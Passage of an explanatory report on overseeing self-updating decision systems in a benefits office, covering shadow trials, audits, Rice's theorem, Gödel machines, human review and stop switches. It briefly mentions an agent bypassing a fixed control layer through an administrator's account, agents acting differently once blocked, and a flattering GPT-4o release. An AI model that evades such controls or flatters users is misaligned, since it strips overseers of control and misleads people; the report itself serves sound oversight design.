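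Some outcomes also arrive late. If appeals take six months, September's rulings concern decisions made in March, and a score based on appeals describes a version of the system that may no longer be in use. *Drift alarms* avoid the wait by using figures available at once, such as the average income of applicants or the share of claims granted.

Such an alarm could have caught the fault in version 14, which went unnoticed for two weeks. Version 14 granted 37 per cent of the 3,000 claims, while the corrected formula grants about 45 per cent of them. If 45 per cent was normal, then after three days and about 640 decisions the office would have seen about 236 grants instead of the expected 286, a gap too large to blame on chance. But the share of grants also falls when heating gets cheaper, so a person has to look into each alarm. The alarm would also miss an update that wrongly refuses 100 people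 and wrongly pays 100 others, because the share of grants would stay the same.

### Shadow cases and staged releases

In a *shadow* trial, the new version processes real claims alongside the old one, but the office acts only on the old one's decisions. To compare their error rates, officials need to check only the claims on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old version is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the new one in 6 per cent, and they disagree on 2 per cent of claims, with the old version right in three out of four disagreements. A trial of about 1,600 claims would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase in errors, and officials would have to check only about 32 of them. With a separate random sample for each version, they would have to check more than 16,000 decisions in total.

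A shadow trial doesn't detect mistakes that the old and new versions both make, so the office still needs random checks. It also works less well for choosing whom to investigate, because the office learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. It doesn't show how people react either. If the new version asks for one more payslip, nobody in the trial receives the request, so nobody gives up on a claim because of it. When the system is a software agent, the trial has to block its letters, payments and changes to files, and after the first blocked action the agent may behave differently from how it would in service.

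A *staged release* does show reactions. The new version decides a random sample of claims, for example 5 per cent, and the office extends it to more claims if the results are good. If the office had released version 14 this way, it would have wrongly refused about 12 people in two weeks instead of 240. But with only 150 claims in the trial, the office might well have attributed the lower share of grants to chance. A shadow run on all 3,000 claims would have found all 240 people without refusing any of them.

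| | Shadow trial | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the new version's mistakes | Nobody | The people in the trial |
| Checks needed to compare versions | Few | Many |
| Shows how claimants and staff react | No | Yes |
| Equal treatment | Unaffected | Two identical claims may get different answers on the same day |

An office can run a shadow trial first and then a staged release. During the staged release, an official could decide every claim that the new version would refuse and the old one would grant, which would remove most of the legal difficulty. Each stage should last long enough for results to come in. OpenAI extended its flattering version of GPT-4o to all users within a day, so everyone already had it by the time the company could see the problem.

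### What public auditors have found

National audit offices started preparing for learning systems before they had encountered many of them. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint white paper in November 2020, according to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in the journal of the audit offices' international association, INTOSAI, reports that public auditors had little guidance and that Norway's office led the work. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the white paper draws on the five offices' experience with ordinary software projects, pilot audits of machine learning and research, and includes a catalogue of audit questions. The British office said in National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial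 intelligence models* that it had not seen many machine learning models in public decision-making but expected more.

The Netherlands has gone furthest in publishing results. *Understanding algorithms* (2021), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), reported no fully self-learning algorithms in central government. Some systems learned, but always with a person involved. The court also drew up a framework of basic requirements, which the government had lacked, covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics.

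In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied this framework to nine algorithms in use. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). The three that met them were technically simple. One sends traffic fines to the right address, one supplies municipalities with signals for checking welfare payments, and one helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive. The court chose high-risk, high-impact algorithms, so the two-thirds that fell short is not an estimate for the whole government.

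Only one of the nine algorithms audited could learn. It was a police system that predicted where and when crime would occur. The findings on change and control therefore apply mostly to systems that don't learn. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The full report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), adds that three of these six, including the benefits agency Toeslagen, could not properly tell who had the right to change the algorithm.

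The agency that checks passport photographs had outsourced the development and management of its software without clear agreements with the supplier. It could no longer verify that the program still served its purpose. Other organisations took the absence of error messages as proof that everything worked. Most did not check for bias, and several did not compare predictions with results, although they could have.

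A support scheme for businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic came closest to the problem of updates. The agency in charge used its experience to update its risk model and submitted interim changes to the ministry, where people checked them. But those people lacked the most important evidence, because the agency had no analysis of the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. Nobody therefore knew whether the model's approvals and the refusals that followed its warnings were right.

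An audit also cannot stop a system. The court found in 2022 that the police had not checked their crime prediction system for bias or assessed its effects on privacy. The police kept using it until December 2025, then concluded that its operational value was unclear because they had never set clear goals or measurable criteria for success, according to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*.

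Later work suggests that auditors examine only a small share of the systems in use. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported using or having used 433 AI systems, 167 of them experimental. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent were in the public register. A ministerial letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), states that the court examines three algorithms in its yearly audit. At that rate, auditing all 433 would take about 144 years, and a system that updates monthly would go through about 1,700 versions in that time.

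In 2026 the court examined, among other systems, iTrechter, which the Dutch police use to work with profiles. According to the court's answers to parliament, in Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the police use objective information to justify which characteristics a profile contains, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, and a public prosecutor reviews the justifications. But the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination and had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. For about half of the profiles examined, they had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data. Parts of the software were so old that the police could not always demonstrate normal security.

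These audits suggest that many public bodies would struggle to supervise a self-modifying system, since some could not say who was able to change a system that was supposed to stay the same. None of the audits tested how a self-modifying system behaves over time.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Samples always leave some doubt about whether every future version will behave properly, and a theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice limits how far proof can remove that doubt. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Such a property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of this kind.

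No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever pay a claimant more than €400. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program P and write a new program that first runs P and, if P finishes, pays everyone €500. The new program breaks the €400 limit only if P finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any program P will eventually finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

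The theorem is about arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory. Real computers have neither, and in principle someone could go through every state of a small one. But even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The more useful way out is to restrict what the program can be. Suppose the heating formula may change only its two weights, the weight on heating always stays between 1.9 and 2.1, and the weight on children always stays between 4.5 and 5.5. Simple multiplication then covers every version the system could ever produce:

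| Household | Lowest score | Highest score | Result with a threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% of income on heating, no children | 51.3 | 56.7 | Every version pays |
| 15% of income on heating, no children | 28.5 | 31.5 | Every version refuses |
| Maria: 18% of income on heating, three children | 47.7 | 54.3 | Depends on the version |

The office has also proved that higher heating costs never lower a score, because the weight on heating is always positive. It has not proved that Maria will be treated the same every week, and the calculation shows that the office can't promise this without narrower limits. No calculation about the formula can determine whether a household that spends 27 per cent of its income on heating is legally entitled to the payment.

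A checker for more complicated programs can stay reliable if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The office would reject every update that comes without a proof the checker can verify. It would lose some good updates, but a bad one could get through only if the checker had a fault or the office had chosen the wrong property to check.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world, for example by deciding claims, and may do this poorly. The other searches for proofs, using *axioms* (statements it takes as given) that describe the computer, the program's own starting code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function.

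The search runs through pairs of a new program and a proof. Before it may switch, it has to prove a statement of this form:

expected utility if it switches now > expected utility if it keeps the current program

If the machine keeps its current program, it can continue searching and may find a better one later. The value of keeping the program therefore includes the value of the alternatives it could still discover. A change that looks good now but would block a much better one later does not qualify. Schmidhuber proves that any switch the machine makes is in this sense the best available choice. The machine can also rewrite its proof search, but it must first show that the rewrite is worthwhile, taking into account its effects on later changes.

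The guarantee depends on the axioms. If the benefits office gave such a machine the axiom "a demand that nobody contests is correct", the machine could prove that it should check more people who rarely contest demands. The proof would be valid, but the axiom is false because people who overlook a letter don't contest the demand in it, even when the demand is wrong. The axioms may contain probabilities, so the office need not predict each claimant's behaviour, but it still has to state which probabilities are possible. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. If they contradict each other, the machine can prove anything, including that a harmful rewrite is useful. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

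The guarantee is also relative to the utility function. Like the realistic agent described earlier, the machine evaluates every change by its present function, including changes to that function, so replacing euros recovered per hour with a fairer objective would not count as an improvement. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine does best by becoming dumb. If its only task is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof search.

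A Gödel machine must also reject every improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But people constantly adopt changes on good evidence without proof, and a public body that insisted on proof could hardly change anything, even a form. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proof, so it can't guarantee that its changes are improvements.

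Finding the proofs is another obstacle. Schmidhuber's first search method gives each proof-writing program a share of the computing time that shrinks with its length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 50 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10⁵⁰. The machine may later switch to a faster method, but only after proving that the new one is better. The paper contains no experiments. Nobody could write down axioms for a benefits office that were both complete enough to use and known to be true. A public body can still learn from the design that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small fixed checker could supervise a large program that changes.

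### An outer layer the system cannot edit

A more practical approach is to leave the changing program unproven and put a small, fixed program around it. Every output passes through this outer layer, which blocks whatever the office has ruled out. The layer can enforce the €400 limit on any program, even one that rewrites its own code, because it only has to compare each payment with €400. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, since nobody has to predict what the inner program will do. SCOOT already works much like this, with limits on green lights that its timing program cannot change.

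For the heating formula, the outer layer could contain these rules:

- The system can only grant €400, refuse a claim or pass it to an official.
- It cannot refuse a household that spends 27 per cent or more of its income on heating.
- If it wants to refuse a claim that the last audited version would grant, an official decides.
- It can read the file of appeal results but cannot change that file, the decision log or the outer layer.

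The third rule would have sent Maria's claim to an official, along with the other 239 that version 14 wrongly refused, or about 17 files a day. The rule also keeps a snapshot audit useful after the system has changed, because the system can automatically refuse only claims that the audited version would also have refused. Officials will receive more files as the system differs more from the audited version, and this increase is a sign that the office needs a new audit.

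The protection holds only if the layer contains no mistakes, every output passes through it and the system has no way to change it. The last condition depends on access rights, so an instruction not to touch the layer is not enough. If an agent can use an administrator's account or have another program make a payment, it can get around the layer without changing it.

Even a perfect layer stops only what somebody has managed to write as a rule. It can compare a payment with €400 but can't detect a misleading letter to a claimant. It may also miss harm that builds up over many permitted steps. When the benefits model moved its checks towards people who rarely contest a demand, each check was allowed on its own. To catch this, the layer would have to count checks by group over time, and the office would have to know beforehand which groups to count.

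Tighter rules also leave the system less room to adapt. If the layer sends every changed decision to an official, the system can hardly respond to new circumstances without staff, and the office might be better off with a retrained system. If the layer lets more changed decisions through, the audit covers less of what the system does.

The outer layer also has to change sometimes. When parliament raises the payment to €450, somebody has to change the limit that day or the system will underpay everyone. The office therefore needs a short list of people who may edit the layer, a second person who approves each edit, and a record of each edit and approval. Six of the nine Dutch organisations could not have drawn up such a list because they did not know enough about who had access to their own algorithms.

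## Human oversight and responsibility for changes nobody wrote

Most of the safeguards described so far rely at some point on an official to decide claims that an outer layer holds back, approve a new version or respond to an alarm. The term *human oversight* covers three separate tasks: reviewing individual decisions, approving changes to the system, and stopping it. Someone who does one well may be unable to do the others.

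### Reviewing, approving and stopping

| | Reviewing a decision | Approving a change | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should Maria get €400? | Should the weight on heating fall from 2 to 1.8? | Should the formula decide any more claims today? |
| Information | Her file, the law and the reasons for the score | Both versions and their results on the same claims | Alarms, complaints and the number of people affected |
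| Time | Minutes per claim | Hours or days per version | Minutes, at any hour |
| Skill | Benefits law | Benefits law and statistics | Recognising a failure and running the fallback |
| Authority | To overrule the score | To refuse a release | To halt the service without asking first |

An official who reviewed Maria's refusal on 10 March would have seen a score of 47.4 and a threshold of 50. She might have known enough about heating costs to grant the claim anyway, but she couldn't have told from one file that the weight had just fallen, or that 239 other people would lose €400 for the same reason. An official who ran both versions on old claims before the release would have seen many results change, though she would have known little about any of the households. In the Dutch childcare case, staff couldn't properly review even single decisions, because they couldn't see why the model had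 selected an application.

The usual classifications of human oversight leave out the approval of changes to the system itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people *in* the loop, who approve each decision; people *on* the loop, who monitor the system and step in for exceptions; and people *over* the loop, who set objectives and review overall performance. A public body could have people in all three roles and still deploy versions of the system that nobody had looked at.

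### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Most laws on oversight concern single decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. They often follow wrong recommendations, a tendency known as *automation bias*, and when they overrule an algorithm, they are often wrong to do so. London police officers judged computer-generated face matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Explaining an algorithm's results can increase people's trust in wrong ones. In one exception Green mentions, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's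 errors.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could control how many were wrong:

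| Correct suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds, so many of them gave up an answer they would have got right alone. They also ignored good advice, since those with a perfect chatbot got only 65 per cent of hard questions right, compared with 22 per cent in the control group. The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas an official with a real file could.

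Warning people that an AI may lead them to discriminate doesn't necessarily stop them from following it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy choose between two applicants, 12 times each. One group worked alone. A second got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got them from an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The third group was told that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow it as the second group was to follow the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

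Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public on a target identification task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, perhaps because of their training, though the researchers say they can't prove this.

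None of these experiments took place in a working benefits office, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. An office therefore has to measure its own reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors they look at. The benefits office could test this assumption by mixing 50 invented claims with known errors into an official's normal work. If the official finds 20, the office should plan on a rate nearer 40 per cent.

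Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence and submit it for public approval before they adopt an algorithm. Without such evidence, a promise that staff have the final say means little. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines such a promise in a public register entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers, and calls it a "comforting but shaky reassurance".

### When an update makes experience misleading

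Officials learn from experience when they can trust a system, so an update that improves the system can make their use of it worse. Suppose a checker at the benefits office notices that the model is usually wrong about people who have moved house. Eight in ten of these claims on her list turn out to be correct, so she starts to set them aside after a quick look. Then an update lowers the weight on changes of address. These claims now reach her list only if other facts make them suspicious, and six in ten contain an error. If she keeps to her habit, she misses six errors for every ten claims she sets aside, up from two.

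Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying problem *update opacity*. It occurs when experts who inspect a system cannot say why, in general, the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. An ordinary explanation doesn't solve this, because it covers only the current version. The problem can also arise between regional offices that refit the same model on their own cases. An official who transfers from one to the other may bring habits that don't suit the new office's version.

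Hatherley draws on a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that updates can make people and software perform much worse together until the users adjust. If the checker needs 100 results to notice the new pattern and gets 25 a week, she needs four weeks. With monthly updates, she would be adjusting almost all the time.

One objection is that human experts also change their advice without saying why. Hatherley accepts that this causes trouble too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent unexplained changes to the rules on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful. But a colleague can answer questions about why she changed her mind.

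The checker's case shows that the office has to test an updated model together with the people who use it. Higher accuracy in tests of the model alone isn't enough to justify leaving users without an understanding of the update.

Hatherley considers several remedies. Developers could issue an "update card" with each version, but nobody would keep up with one every other day. They could build explanations that compare two versions, but these might be only approximate and would give busy staff more to read. They could also favour updates with a high *compatibility score*:

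compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

If the formula with a weight of 2 was right about all 3,000 heating claims, version 14 was right about 2,760 of them, a score of 92 per cent. A high score means fewer surprises, but requiring one can block useful improvements. The office also needs to know the right answers to calculate the score, and it often doesn't know them.

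For now, Hatherley's preferred remedy is a model that people can read. If the model has three weights, the office can tell the checker exactly what changed and by how much. She can then correct her habits the same day, although she can't judge from the numbers alone whether the change was justified.

### How many officials the updates need

Reviewing every decision takes more staff than most offices have. At ten minutes each, reviewing 100,000 claims a month takes about 16,700 hours. If each official works 140 hours a month, the office needs about 119 officials. If it has only six, they have 30 seconds per claim, which is enough to read the score but not the file.

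The number of officials needed to approve changes depends on how often the system changes:

officials = updates per month × hours per review ÷ 140

The table uses the two-day review from the earlier example, or 14 working hours:

| Update | Versions per month | Officials needed | Time per version with one official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 | 0.1 | 140 hours |
| Weekly | 4 | 0.4 | 35 hours |
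| Nightly | 30 | 3 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| After each completed check | 1,000 | 100 | 8 minutes |

Three officials have enough hours between them to review nightly updates, but each review still takes two days. The office must either run every version late or release it before the review is finished.

Approval becomes a formality when the official has no time to find faults or no practical way to refuse. If one update in 20 were faulty and she caught every faulty one, she would have only about a 5 per cent chance of approving 60 in a row. An official who has refused none in 60 reviews is therefore either seeing unusually good updates or missing bad ones. The office can find out which by giving her an update with a deliberate fault.

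Updating less often is the simplest way to give her more time. A monthly refit needs only 14 hours of review a month, but the office may use outdated weights for weeks after an event like the demolition of the housing blocks.

The office could also let the system prepare changes every night and release them as a group each month. For a formula, this is almost the same as a monthly refit, since only the latest weights count. Grouping matters more for an agent that writes notes. An official who reads 30 new notes together can spot two that contradict each other, but if the group does badly in a trial, she has to find out which note caused the problem. She can find a single faulty note in five trials by testing half of the remaining candidates each time, as long as the fault doesn't depend on another note.

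The office could instead have an official review only the updates that seem risky, such as those that change more than 0.5 per cent of decisions. If three of 30 nightly updates exceed this limit, the reviews take 42 hours instead of 420, but the other 27 updates go into service without review. Because small changes add up, the office should compare every version with the last one an official approved. In France, the unreviewed updates might also fail the requirement of control and validation if the system decides alone. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and recommends recording what triggers action and who can scrutinise the assessment.

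Slower updates are probably the best choice for the benefits office, since its results arrive slowly anyway. Reviewing changes according to their risk makes more sense for a service like Greece's border tests.

### The responsibility gap

Nobody chose the weight of 1.8 that cost Maria her payment. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that in such cases there may be nobody whom we can justly hold responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

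1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in service changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Often nobody can supervise it closely either, because it works too fast, knows more than its supervisor or would cost too much to watch.
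4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, so it cannot avoid the gap by giving them up.

Responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on who controls it. The operator is responsible when the machine works as its manual describes, and otherwise the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it makes some errors as part of its normal operation.

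The main reply is that people control more than the individual output. They chose the update rule, put the system into service and left it running. They couldn't foresee a weight of 1.8 on 10 March, but they could foresee that the weight would change without anyone looking at it and that some changes would be harmful. We hold people responsible for taking careless risks even when they can't predict who will get hurt. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he treats this as a separate point. For a public body this point is central, because the body controls the decision to expose claimants to a changing system.

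The claim that society can't do without learning machines is also weak here. Matthias has in mind planetary exploration, or cancer diagnosis in places without a senior pathologist. The benefits office could use a static formula or refit it once a year. If the office says that supervision costs too much, it has made a financial choice and can be held responsible for it.

### Who answers for version 14

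Matthias's argument applies best to the caseworker. Suppose the office had asked a caseworker to confirm Maria's refusal in 30 seconds. The caseworker did not choose the update rule and could not have known about the new weight. She would be responsible for what was in her power, such as reporting a run of strange refusals, but not for a staffing level that left her no time to open the file.

In practice, the person overseeing an algorithm may get the blame for its errors. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect face match. The technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that oversight policies encourage this, because they let agency leaders and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

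A supplier's responsibility depends on what went wrong. If a supplier wrote the refitting program that treated missed deadlines as evidence of reasonable heating costs, it made an ordinary programming error that a test with one late appeal could have revealed. There is no responsibility gap in that case, even though the system was learning. The case would be harder if the program had worked correctly and the weight had fallen because a few genuine appeals happened to go the same way. The supplier should then answer for whether it told the office how far a few appeals could move the weight.

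The authority has the weakest excuse because it decided to refit the formula every night, to skip approval and to run it without an alarm. It also owes Maria a lawful decision, whether or not anybody is to blame.

Sensible limits, tests and alarms will not prevent every harm. Punishing an official for the harm that remains would be unfair, and officials who feared such punishment might refuse every useful update. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through taxation and insurance. The authority can likewise compensate Maria from public funds without finding anyone at fault. She is still entitled to an explanation, and the authority can make sure that somebody has to give one by naming an official who decides each month, in writing, whether the updates may continue.

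### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
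- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

*Better together* suggests that the anomalies may include unfair results. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that only the provider has a duty concerning awareness of automation bias, although office workload may cause much of that bias. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both laws for containing too little on the quality of oversight and the overseers' place in the organisation.

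Article 14 covers reviewing decisions and stopping the system, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each update. An overseer could do everything the article lists and still learn about a new weight only from its results.

### A stop that works

A self-modifying system needs two switches, one to stop its updates and one to stop its decisions. If the office had stopped only the updates on 24 March, the formula would have kept using the weight of 1.8 to refuse people. Stopping only the decisions would have left the faulty refit running, as would a rollback alone. The office also has to be able to manage without any formula.

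A safe state for a heating payment must still get money to people, so the office needs a *manual fallback*, a way for officials to decide claims themselves. Version 14 handled 3,000 claims in two weeks. Deciding them by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take 1,000 hours, or about 14 officials working full time. If only five officials know how to do this, 1,950 people will still be waiting after two weeks. The office could reduce the backlog by letting the last approved formula grant claims and sending only its 1,660 refusals to officials, which would take about eight people.

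Officials who would decide claims if the system failed need practice. Green cites research showing that skills can deteriorate when a machine takes over part of the work. Each official could decide a few claims a month without seeing the formula's result, which would also give the office an independent check on the formula. The fallback needs paper or electronic forms, access to claimants' files and a way to make payments that doesn't depend on the failed system.

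The person on duty must be allowed to stop the system herself. If she needs a director's signature on a Saturday night, the system will keep deciding claims until Monday. The office can set conditions in advance, for example that she must stop the system if the share of refusals rises by a quarter in three days. It can also promise not to penalise her for a false alarm.

If a supplier runs the system, the stop button in the office may only prevent staff from using the results, while the supplier's updates continue. The contract should give the authority the right to freeze the current version, refuse a new one and reach the supplier's engineers at any hour. It should treat security repairs separately, because blocking them during a freeze could leave claimants' data exposed. The authority should also test the arrangement, for example by switching the formula off for a day without warning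 and timing how long the first claimant waits for a correct decision.
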